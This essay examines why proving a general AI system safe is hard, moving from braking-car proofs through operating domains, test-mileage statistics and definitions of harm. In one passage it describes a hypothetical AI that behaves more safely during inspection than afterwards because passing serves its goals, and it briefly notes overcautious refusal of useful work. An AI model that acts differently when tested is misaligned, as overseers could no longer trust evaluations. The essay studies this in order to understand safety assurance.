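# Proving that a general AI system stays within safe limits: why it is hard

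## What it takes to prove that a machine stays within safe limits

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a machine, under stated conditions, never does what its makers count as harm. Engineers have produced such proofs for a limited range of machines. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and ACAS X, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Each has one job, in surroundings that a few equations describe well enough. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can pursue goals competently across almost any field, including in situations its makers did not foresee. Anyone trying to prove something comparable about an AGI would have to work out every part of the argument again for a machine without a fixed job. The parts are easiest to see in a simple case, a car that has to stop before it reaches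 an obstacle.

### The parts of a safety proof

Before anyone can prove that the car is safe, someone has to define "safe" in a specification, a precise and usually mathematical statement of what a system must do or must never do. For the car, the specification might be that the distance to the obstacle never falls below zero. Verification means showing that the car meets the specification, and validation means showing that the specification captures what people need. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that engineers can in principle carry out verification with perfect accuracy, but not validation.

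Validation can fail even when the mathematics is correct. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved several versions of safety for the same kind of robot. Under one version, "passive safety", a robot counts as safe if it is standing still in any collision. This allows the robot to stop in the path of something that can no longer avoid it, so they also proved a stricter version that requires the robot to leave others enough room to brake. Both theorems are true, but a buyer still has to decide which version to ask for, and further proofs can't settle that.

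Verification also needs a world model and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world. The verifier is the procedure that uses this model to check a system or a proposed action against the specification. The "guaranteed safe AI" programme also requires a specification, a world model and a verifier. A verifier can be a person working by hand or a program such as KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Platzer describes. KeYmaera X handles machines that combine computer decisions with physical motion, and its users have to trust fewer than 2,000 lines of its code.

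Most proofs of this kind work by finding a safe set, which is a set of states that contains no harmful state and that the system never leaves once inside. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. Suppose that some quantity $h$ is zero or positive in the set and negative everywhere else. Then, given some smoothness, the system stays inside if and only if $h$ is never falling at the edge, where $h = 0$. This turns a claim about the whole future into a check on the boundary. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) similarly argues that a good traffic rule replaces the question of whether a crash will ever happen with a condition that the car can check now.

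Safety in this sense is easy to achieve if nothing else matters, since even a parked car has it. Ames and colleagues therefore distinguish safety, meaning that bad things do not happen, from liveness, meaning that good things eventually do. The distinction goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, includes both properties in the specification, as an upper bound on what a system may do and a lower bound on what it must be able to do. The upper bound alone would allow a system that refuses every useful task.

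### Three places to draw a safe area

A safe area is any limit that a system is meant to stay within. The limit can apply to operating conditions, actions or effects. A limit on operating conditions might allow a car to drive only on dry, straight roads, at no more than 20 metres per second. Engineers call such a set of conditions an operational design domain. A limit on actions might require the controller to order full braking by the time the car is a certain distance from an obstacle. A limit on effects might allow any action as long as the car does not hit anything.

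People care about a machine's effects, but a designer can only give its controller a rule about actions. Following that rule produces the right effects only under the right conditions. The proof for the car shows that if those conditions hold and the controller follows the rule, the effect stays within its limit.

### The braking car, worked in full

Let the car drive at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$. Its brakes slow it at rate $b$, and they take hold only after a delay $t$ from the moment the controller orders braking. Suppose that the car holds its speed until then. It covers a distance $vt$ during the delay. Braking from $v$ to a standstill takes $v/b$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/(2b)$. The car therefore has to order braking while

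$$d \ge vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

With $v = 20$ m/s (72 km/h), $t = 0.5$ s and $b = 5$ m/s², the machine travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 while braking, so the rule requires 50 metres.

To see why a car that keeps to this rule never hits the obstacle, write $\tau$ for the time left until the brakes take hold. It equals $t$ as long as nobody has ordered braking, then counts down to zero. Now follow the margin

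$$m = d - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

While the car cruises, $d$ shrinks and so does $m$. The controller orders braking no later than when $m$ reaches zero. During the delay, $d$ and $v\tau$ both shrink by $v$ metres each second, so $m$ stays constant. Once the brakes engage, $\tau$ is zero and the speed drops by $b$ each second. The term $v^2/(2b)$ then falls at the rate $v$, as does $d$, so $m$ still stays constant. Therefore $m$ never becomes negative. Since $d$ is $m$ plus two terms that are never negative, $d$ never becomes negative either.

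The states with $m \ge 0$ are the safe set, and $m$ corresponds to Nagumo's $h$. In the tightest case, where the order comes at exactly 50 metres, the car has 40 metres left when the brakes take hold. Two seconds later it has 10 metres left and is moving at 10 m/s. After two more seconds it stops with its bumper just touching the obstacle. To leave a gap, a designer replaces "at least" with "more than".

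Published proofs follow the same pattern with more terms. Mitsch and colleagues let their robot accelerate at up to $A$ during the delay, and the required distance becomes

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}t^2 + vt\right).$$

With the car's numbers and $A = 2$ m/s², this gives a little over 54 metres instead of 50. A theorem prover checked the proof, which covers every value of the symbols, every position of a stationary obstacle and every curve the robot may steer within its limits, and no series of test drives could cover all of these cases.

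If the obstacle is another car, the rule needs an assumption about its driver. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out such a rule, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from the company Mobileye. The required gap is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's, assuming that the front car brakes no harder than a fixed rate. Hasuo quotes sample values: a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of at most 2 m/s², and braking at 4 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front car. With both cars at 20 m/s, the required gap is about 34 metres. The proof is by induction. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car brakes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, so each stretch of time without a collision is followed by another.

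But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, the induction breaks and there might be an accident. Treating every car ahead as stationary would remove the assumption, but it would raise the gap in the sample case to about 59 metres. They reject the idea because traffic could not flow normally. Hasuo's version also excludes the case where a comet hits the front car and stops it dead. Every such proof deliberately leaves out some cases.

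### The same car on a wet road

If rain wets the road and halves $b$ to 2.5 m/s², the car still travels 10 metres during the delay but now needs 80 metres to brake, so the required distance rises to 90 metres. A car following the old rule orders braking 50 metres from the obstacle. It has only 40 metres left when the brakes take hold, so it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

The proof is still correct in the rain. It shows that the car stops in time *if* its brakes deliver 5 m/s². In the rain they deliver less, so the proof no longer guarantees that the car will stop in time.

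To fix this, the designer can choose parameters to suit the road conditions, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. But the car must then determine the conditions from its sensors, because the theorem can't supply them. Alternatively, the designer can assume the worst conditions everywhere. If ice allows braking at 1 m/s², the rule then requires a distance of 210 metres even on a dry road, which makes the car of little use.

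Platzer illustrates the general problem with a joke about a verified model of a bouncing ball. If you rename the file "car" and run the proof again, it still succeeds, but no actual car is any safer. Engineers have to show that the model fits the real machine, as well as that it is built correctly. Even a good model leaves things out on purpose. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in verifying the Mobileye rules, explains that the rules use position along the lane, which leaves out the shape of the road and keeps the equations of motion simple.

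One way to narrow the gap is to check the model while the machine runs. Platzer describes monitors, themselves proved correct, that compare sensor readings with what the model allows and switch to a safe fallback when the two disagree. This helps, but part of the proof then depends on checks made during operation, which must detect a problem early enough for the fallback to work. If the first sign of poor grip comes when the car brakes 50 metres from the obstacle, the monitor will detect the problem too late to prevent a crash.

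### From a proof to an assurance

A proof applies to a mathematical model of a system, but an aircraft passenger wants assurance about what will happen in the real world. Bloomfield and Rushby describe assurance as a justified claim that a system will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them only very rarely. For a catastrophic failure of a commercial aircraft, "very rarely" means about once in a billion hours of flight.

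Testing alone cannot prove that a system stays within safe limits. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, someone who has watched a system run for $n$ hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, can give only about even odds that it will run for another $n$. Supporting a claim about a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, which is around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. But if careful analysis has already made engineers 95% confident that the system contains no faults, $n$ hours without failure make another $10n$ likely. Both proof and testing are needed, because analysis gives a reason to expect few faults and experience gives evidence about the assumptions behind the analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby add that finding and stating those assumptions about the environment, which is the step that failed on the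 wet road, is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the work.

The same point applies to more ambitious machines. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for proving things about AGI but still treats formal proofs as especially strong probabilistic evidence, because conclusions drawn from uncertain assumptions are themselves uncertain.

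### What the braking proof relied on

The meaning of AGI has become unclear. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) replied that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scored the earlier GPT-5 at 57% of the way there. It helps to separate how capable a system is from how general it is, as Musser does in a survey of these disputes, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Generality causes most of the difficulty in a safety proof, and a system can be general enough to cause it long before everyone agrees to call the system AGI.

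The braking proof went through because five things were in place, and with a general system each of them is in doubt.

- It needed only a few measurable variables: a distance, a speed and a clock. A general system may act on a bank account, a laboratory or a conversation, and nobody has a list of the variables that matter in all of them.
- The dynamics were known, apart from one number that depended on the weather. The actions of a general system work through markets, software and other people, for which no equations of similar accuracy exist.
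- Everyone agreed that hitting the obstacle was the harm. A system that can work in any field can also do damage in any field, including kinds of damage that people dispute or have not thought of.
- The controller had few possible outputs, in effect to brake or not to brake. A system that writes text and programs has far more possible outputs than anyone could examine one by one.
- The machine stayed the same from one day to the next. A general system may learn, and its owners may give it new tools and permissions, so that, in an example of Gopinath's, an answer that was harmless as advice starts a payment.

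## Why a general system has no fixed operating domain

The braking proof assumed a dry road, a known speed and an obstacle that stays where it is. An engineer could write that short list of conditions because the car has one job. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that anyone could write one for an AGI. They reach that view by comparing machines whose behaviour is progressively harder to foresee.

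### From the toaster to the chess program

The designer of a toaster imagines what a hot wire will do to a slice of bread. Nothing inside the toaster represents the purpose of making toast, so if someone puts a cloth in the slot, the toaster heats the cloth, which may catch fire. The engineers of a nuclear reactor likewise imagine valves sticking, computers failing and the core heating up, and they design the reactor so that none of these events becomes a catastrophe. This method protects people only from the events that the designers foresee.

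This method already fails for Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not store a good move for every position, because there are far too many. Even if they had, the program would have played only as well as they did, and they were not world champions. So they gave up the ability to predict its moves, but they could still be justifiably confident that the moves would tend to lead to positions that the rules of chess count as won. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a non-local criterion, because it specifies where the moves should lead without specifying the moves themselves.

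Deep Blue operated in one domain, chess, and could not even play checkers. People do millions of different things to feed themselves, and these activities share only their result, so no compact description of the behaviour covers them all. People have also walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors ever had to cope with a vacuum. For a machine that can act across so many domains, Bostrom and Yudkowsky write, there may be "no local specification of good behavior", meaning no simple rule about the actions themselves that separates good from bad in every domain. The specification has to mention consequences, for example by requiring the system to do only things whose consequences do not harm people. A designer can build that property only into a system that works out the consequences of its actions, which a toaster cannot do.

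They admit that this assurance sounds strange, like an engineer promising that an aeroplane's design is very safe while having no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. But they see no other possible guarantee for a general system that works on problems nobody foresaw. Inspectors might be able to confirm that the system is looking for harmless solutions, without knowing which solution it will find. Since nobody can verify safe behaviour in every context, they conclude, "we must verify what the system is trying to do". Checking a machine's aims is also hard, and it may not be possible.

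The argument is persuasive about effects but proves less about actions. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could guarantee that every move would be legal, because a short program can check legality one move at a time. The braking rule works the same way and holds however unpredictable the car's route-planning software is. Unpredictability does not rule out a guarantee if someone can check for the harm at the moment of action, but it becomes a serious obstacle when the harm depends on the setting. A command to delete a folder may tidy up one computer and destroy a hospital's only copy of its records on another, and a checker cannot tell which from the command alone. The chess comparison also understates the difficulty for AGI, because the rules of chess define "won" exactly and nobody has an equally exact definition of "harmful".

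Users make the problem worse. According to *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, people who have a general system will have reasons to use it in more and more environments. This makes it hard to construct a valid sandbox test, a trial run in a closed imitation of the conditions of use, because testers have to know those conditions beforehand. People writing requirements have to know them too. The essay adds that an AGI's domain of action may have no limits, or limits that nobody can predict. It also quotes a 2012 paper on Air Force systems by Hinchman and colleagues, who found that full testing was becoming impossible even for much simpler autonomous machines. They wrote that testers could state only that, after a given amount of testing, the system appears to be safe.

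### What an operating domain contains

Carmakers write down the operating conditions in an operational design domain, a term defined in SAE J3016, an engineering standard for driving automation. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid quote the definition, which covers weather and other surroundings, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic and road. Engineers use the domain to decide what data to collect and which situations to test.

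Regulators also use the concept of an operating domain. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, needs approval from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for the domain in which it carries passengers. According to a Waymo filing, the DMV approved a larger domain in November 2025, allowing the company to operate in San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of the state.

Large language models came to market with no such document. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this is why nobody can properly assess them. Most auditors test a model's general properties, but hazards arise when it is used. A model without a stated use has so many possible applications, each with its own risks, that Khlaaf calls the evaluation "intractable". She notes that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements,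 not a generic vehicle for every purpose, and she sees no reason to expect a generic certificate for an AI model.

This is close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's premise, and it applies to models that companies already sell. But they focus on the system's aims, while Khlaaf wants someone to define the missing operating domain. She also doubts that good aims would be enough, because a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its makers intended.

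### One assessment for each application

Khlaaf proposes that assessors define a domain for every intended use of a model and assess the risks of each one separately. The definition starts with the field of application, for which she suggests seventeen categories, including law, human health and finance. It also covers the people involved, the channels through which the system takes in data and acts, the protected characteristics of those it may affect, and the assets at stake. The assessors then combine the probability and severity of each hazard.

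*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) makes a similar case from the experience of traditional safety engineering. In its terms, engineers assess "downstream" safety in the context of use, while developers assess "upstream" safety for a model in general. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Even if the two robots were identical, each setting would need its own safety assessment.

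Engineers have tried to assess components without specifying how they will be used, which McDermid and colleagues report is difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have one motor at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Covering all the arrangements was more complex than analysing an actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

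Suppose a hospital uses a model only to summarise discharge notes. Its engineers can list the ways a summary could hurt a patient, such as omitting an allergy or giving the wrong dose. They can decide how often each error is tolerable, test the model on real notes from that hospital, and have a nurse check each summary. They could not take these steps for a language model with no stated domain.

Interpreting test results also requires a defined operating domain. McDermid and colleagues note that developers report jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) succeeding in tens of percent of attempts, while conventional targets for unsafe failures can be one in a million operations or lower. They point out that the importance of this gap depends on the context of use. A high jailbreak rate matters less in a summariser that only ward staff can use than in a public chatbot that can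 provide detailed information about dangerous pathogens.

One drawback of dividing a general system into applications is that real tasks cross the boundaries between them. An assistant that reads a contract, pays a supplier and emails a customer is working in several of Khlaaf's seventeen categories at once. Those categories form 136 pairs and 131,071 possible combinations in all. Assessors would not need to study every combination, but they would need to justify skipping any. Engineers do most safety analysis by hand, according to McDermid and colleagues, who consider this unworkable at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI.

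Some risks also extend beyond any single application. A shipping regulator can examine a model that plans voyages, but McDermid and colleagues observe that such a regulator has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to consider risks outside shipping. It would not find out whether the same model can help someone make a biological weapon. Similarly, someone responsible for a single booking system would not see what happens if the booking systems for every form of transport fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid and colleagues therefore want assessments within each domain as well as assessments across domains by national AI regulators. They describe how to connect the two as a research question.

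Products that people buy for their generality lose the most when their maker states a domain. A narrow tool loses little. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists without doing anything else. Customers of a general assistant, however, pay for help with tasks that nobody listed in advance. If the company declares the domain to be "whatever the customer asks", it excludes nothing, and Khlaaf's original complaint still applies. If it declares something narrower, the model keeps all its other abilities, and the boundary holds only as long as users respect it or a guard outside the model blocks everything else. If anyone can download a model and apply it directly, there may be nobody able to state its domain at all.

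The remedy suits most products, and it works by making a general system less general in use. Engineers can assess each specific use, but nobody can assess the system for every possible use. Khlaaf would probably accept that description, since she thinks it unproductive to insist on first solving the evaluation of general models for all conceivable tasks. But these assessments don't cover new uses, which an AGI is meant to be able to handle.

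### What a clean test record proves

If nobody can list the conditions in advance, it is tempting to skip the list and simply run the system for a long time. The appeal is that statistics requires no understanding of how the machine works. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability $p$ of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without any failure is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. At 95% confidence, statisticians rule out any value of $p$ that would make the record less than 5% likely, so the largest value left satisfies

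$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, all drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system.

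*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. This is the least demanding requirement Kalra and Paddock calculated.

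| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (no failures at all in the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20%, if it is near the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

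By the same method, a single death during the test would raise the requirement in the first row from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The human benchmark also changes during the test. Kalra and Paddock note that American drivers and their cars had improved since 1994, when there were 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

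### Driverless cars on the freeway

Ten years later, by the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the table's first row. That is still far too few miles to support the table's stronger claims about deaths, but it is plenty for assessing injuries and ordinary crashes, and those results are good. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's own comparison with human drivers. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police, across four cities. Its president said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". This is strong evidence about a learned system in real traffic,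 and collecting it didn't require anyone to predict what the system would do.

Waymo began taking the public onto freeways in November 2025, according to James (2025), in *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*. After incidents at roadworks in May 2026, the company took corrective steps, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software could let them enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in the rest of the country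 as well.

Waymo's good crash statistics had not revealed what the regulator considered an urgent danger. The 271 million miles combine many kinds of driving, and few of them can have been through freeway closures. Only 8.6 million of those miles were in Atlanta. If Waymo's cars had caused no deaths there, those miles alone would show only that the local death rate was below about 35 per 100 million miles, about thirty times the human rate. To claim more, the company has to assume that driving in Atlanta resembles driving in Phoenix. That is probably reasonable for most streets, but the corresponding assumption about closed freeways turned out to be wrong.

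Roadworks also show that a car can respect the limits of its operating domain only if it recognises when conditions change. The stretch of Route 101 was a permitted type of road in a permitted area until a crew put out cones. Ryan and McDermid argue that people write operating domains in human categories, such as rain or a pedestrian, while a neural network works with arrays of numbers and may divide up the world quite differently. They show an image-recognition program labelling street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated test car kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle. They propose probing the network to find the domain in which it actually works, but say they are unsure how feasible this is.

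Other surprises have been just as ordinary. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* mentions flooded roads, school buses, and a power cut in San Francisco that put out the traffic signals. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the head of the US road safety agency wrote to the whole industry in July about driverless cars that failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Any human driver would recognise these things, but they are easy to leave off a list.

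The stated domain was useful in one way. Because the permit distinguished freeways from other roads, the DMV could withdraw permission for freeways and leave the city service running. A regulator worried about a general assistant could not suspend only some of its uses like this unless someone had already defined them separately.

### When the conditions of use change

The $3/n$ rule assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes an online discussion of the RAND calculation in which the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini spelled out this assumption. It is roughly true for a car from one month to the next, but it fails in several ways for a general system.

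A change in how people use a model can raise its failure rate above a tested limit, even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose a model completes three million trials without a failure, which puts its failure rate below one in a million. If one trial in a thousand involved moving money, only 3,000 trials tested that task, and they show only that the model fails at it less than about once in 1,000 attempts. Now suppose users discover that the model handles money well, and such requests grow to a tenth of the total. The overall failure rate could then be as high as one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit the test seemed to establish. For a task that never appeared in the test, the results set no limit on the failure rate.

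Drivers can't change the mix of situations a car faces very much, because a car is only used for driving. Users of a general system constantly change the mix of requests it receives, and *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* points out that they have good reasons to. Some users also search for failures on purpose. An attacker who finds a request that triggers a fault can send it repeatedly, even if only one random request in a million would trigger that fault.

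The system changes as well. Strictly speaking, each new version is an untested system, and so is an old version with a new tool. Engineers usually assume that most of the old evidence still applies, and often it does, but this assumption relies on a judgement about how the system works inside, and testing was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. Even repairs raise this problem. The DMV noted that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the corrective steps that followed the incidents in May.

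The trials may not be independent either. A million rewordings of one request count as far fewer than a million independent trials, since a single fault could affect all of them. An AGI might also treat a test differently from real work. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* describes a program that calculates that passing inspection would serve its goals, and so behaves more safely during the inspection than afterwards. No number of clean trials would reveal this, because none of them would be run under the conditions of use.

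Software is much easier to test repeatedly than cars are. A popular model may handle three million requests in a day, and a company can repeat a test of that size for every new version. If the company also specifies an application, as Khlaaf recommends, it can base its tests on the requests people send in that application. For frequent uses where failures are quick and visible, testing on this scale could support strong claims without a proof.

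Someone still has to count the failures, however, which is laborious even for cars. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers threw out roughly a quarter of the crash reports because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or did not describe true crashes. Most other companies do not publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates. A crash happens at a definite time and place, but a model's failure may not be noticed until much later. If a patient follows a model's bad medical advice for a year, or a thief eventually finds a flaw in a program it wrote, the trial counts as a success unless somebody has decided what counts as harm and keeps looking for it.

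## Defining harm and listing what is forbidden

A tester can count a car's crashes because everyone agrees on what a crash is. For a system that can act in any field, someone first has to define harm, and the obvious way to start is to list what is forbidden. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, worked out how a program could obey such a list. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, but the paper's examples are less dramatic. In one, a robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of the highway. In another, a software agent brings disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable documents.

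### Conditions that a planner can check

Weld and Etzioni's agent is a planner, a program that takes a goal and a description of every available action and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They restrict the sequences it may choose. A "dont-disturb" condition forbids the agent to make some statement $C$ false. If $W_0$ is the state of the world at the start and $W_j$ is the state after the $j$-th action, the plan must satisfy

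$$C \text{ true in } W_0 \;\Rightarrow\; C \text{ true in } W_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

A user might protect documents with a "dont-disturb" condition that each one either still exists or has a copy on tape. A "restore" condition is weaker because it only has to hold once the plan is complete. For example, the agent may unpack a compressed file as long as it compresses the file again afterwards. A direct order overrides a "restore" condition but not a "dont-disturb" condition.

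Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each "dont-disturb" condition. Suppose the action would delete a file that has no copy on tape. Weld and Etzioni allow the planner four responses. It can disavow the problem if the effect already held at the start, but here the file still exists. It can confront the problem if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, by planning to avoid them, but this action would delete the file in any circumstances. It can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first. Otherwise it must refuse the action and look for another way to free some space. Each check is fast because its running time grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the condition.

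These conditions can never contradict one another, since they forbid only new violations and an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Rules that require certain things to be true can conflict, and in general no algorithm can decide whether a set of such rules is consistent.

Weld and Etzioni provide a way to express prohibitions, but the user still has to decide what to prohibit. They also leave open several questions about harm that don't fit the format. One is how many resources an agent may consume, since it can't be useful without consuming some. Another is how to treat inaction. Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, and an agent that followed this strictly might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

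Every word on the list also needs a test that the machine can carry out. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* describes a researcher who told the press that a robot met Asimov's First Law because it could avoid people, when it was actually avoiding heat sources. Abstract words are even harder to test for. A programmer might translate "don't deceive" as "don't communicate information you believe to be false", but *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* notes that this permits lies of omission and misleadingly literal answers. A child learning "don't deceive" works out without help that the rule covers these cases.

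Current lists have similar gaps. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for detecting unsafe behaviour by AI agents, sorts harms into categories such as financial, physical and reputational. One category includes poor performance that leads to "flawed conclusions not captured by other harm categories". This catch-all is sensible for reviewing incidents, but a verifier couldn't use it unless someone had already specified which conclusions are harmful.

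Some harms arise only from a combination of things that are each harmless. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on tasks where this is true of the instruction and the screens the agent sees. For example, one page might show that a guest is allergic to nuts, another that a cake contains almonds, and a third that the guest has ordered the cake. A rule against almonds would also block the many orders that hurt nobody, so the rule has to cover a relation between facts that the agent found in different places.

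### What an action leaves unchanged

To check a plan against a condition, the planner needs to know what each action changes and what it leaves alone. Describing what stays the same is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969. If a robot paints a block, logic alone does not imply that the block stays where it was, so somebody has to state that explicitly.

The number of statements needed to describe what actions leave unchanged grows quickly. With three toy blocks on a table, the state consists of 12 facts: whether each block is on each other block (6), whether each is on the table (3) and whether each has a clear top (3). There are 18 moves: 6 from one block to another, 6 from a block to the table and 6 from the table to a block. A complete description has to settle $18 \times 12 = 216$ combinations of a move and a fact. In 60 of them the move changes the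 fact, and in the other 156 someone must state that it does not. With ten blocks there are 3,420 changes and 95,580 statements that a fact stays the same. General rules with variables shorten the list, but its length still grows with the number of kinds of action times the number of kinds of fact.

Planners usually avoid the problem by assuming that an action changes only what its description lists. This removes all 95,580 statements, but any effect missing from the description is then wrongly assumed not to happen. For example, if the description of "delete this file" omits that a payroll program reads the file every month, the planner will treat payroll as unaffected, and a "dont-disturb" condition protecting payroll will not block the deletion.

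Accounting for indirect effects like these is called the ramification problem. When a robot moves block A from B to C, the top of B becomes clear, although the robot did nothing to B. Weld and Etzioni avoid the problem by banning general rules that would imply such effects, so the description of each action must list every fact it changes. That works when an action always has the same few effects. But suppose the planner also tracks which blocks are anywhere above which others. Moving a block from the top of four others to the top of a different five changes nine of these facts, and the same move between shorter piles changes fewer, so the effects depend on the state of the world as well as on the action. When an agent sends an email, the effects depend on who reads it and what that person does next.

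Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent knows the initial state completely, that nothing else changes the world and that actions have predictable effects. Their method suits a program tidying files on a computer where nothing else is changing them. None of these assumptions would hold for an AGI, and Weld and Etzioni say that relaxing them is the most important open question.

### Worse off than otherwise

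A general definition of harm could replace the list. Under the most widely accepted definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) calls this the counterfactual comparative account.

This definition gives the wrong answer in two kinds of case that *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes from the philosophical literature. One is pre-emption. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball that would have killed him anyway hits his body. If life has a value of 1 and death a value of 0, the outcome is worth 0 with or without the heart attack, so by this definition the heart attack did him no harm. In another version from the paper, a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone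 in it, and by this definition the drone did no harm either.

In the omission case, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin has 0 and would otherwise have had 1, so under the definition Batman harmed him, although Batman only failed to do him a favour. This mistake would be serious for a general system, which could help almost anyone at almost any moment and by this standard would harm everyone it did not help.

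Richens and colleagues keep the comparison but let the designer choose what to compare with. The designer names a default action $\bar a$, such as giving a patient no treatment. The harm of the actual action is then

$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U(\text{outcome under } \bar a) - U(\text{actual outcome})\}\big],$$

where $U$ measures how well off the person is, and the average runs over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen.

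They illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival rates alone don't distinguish the two, but half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while that of treatment 1 is zero.

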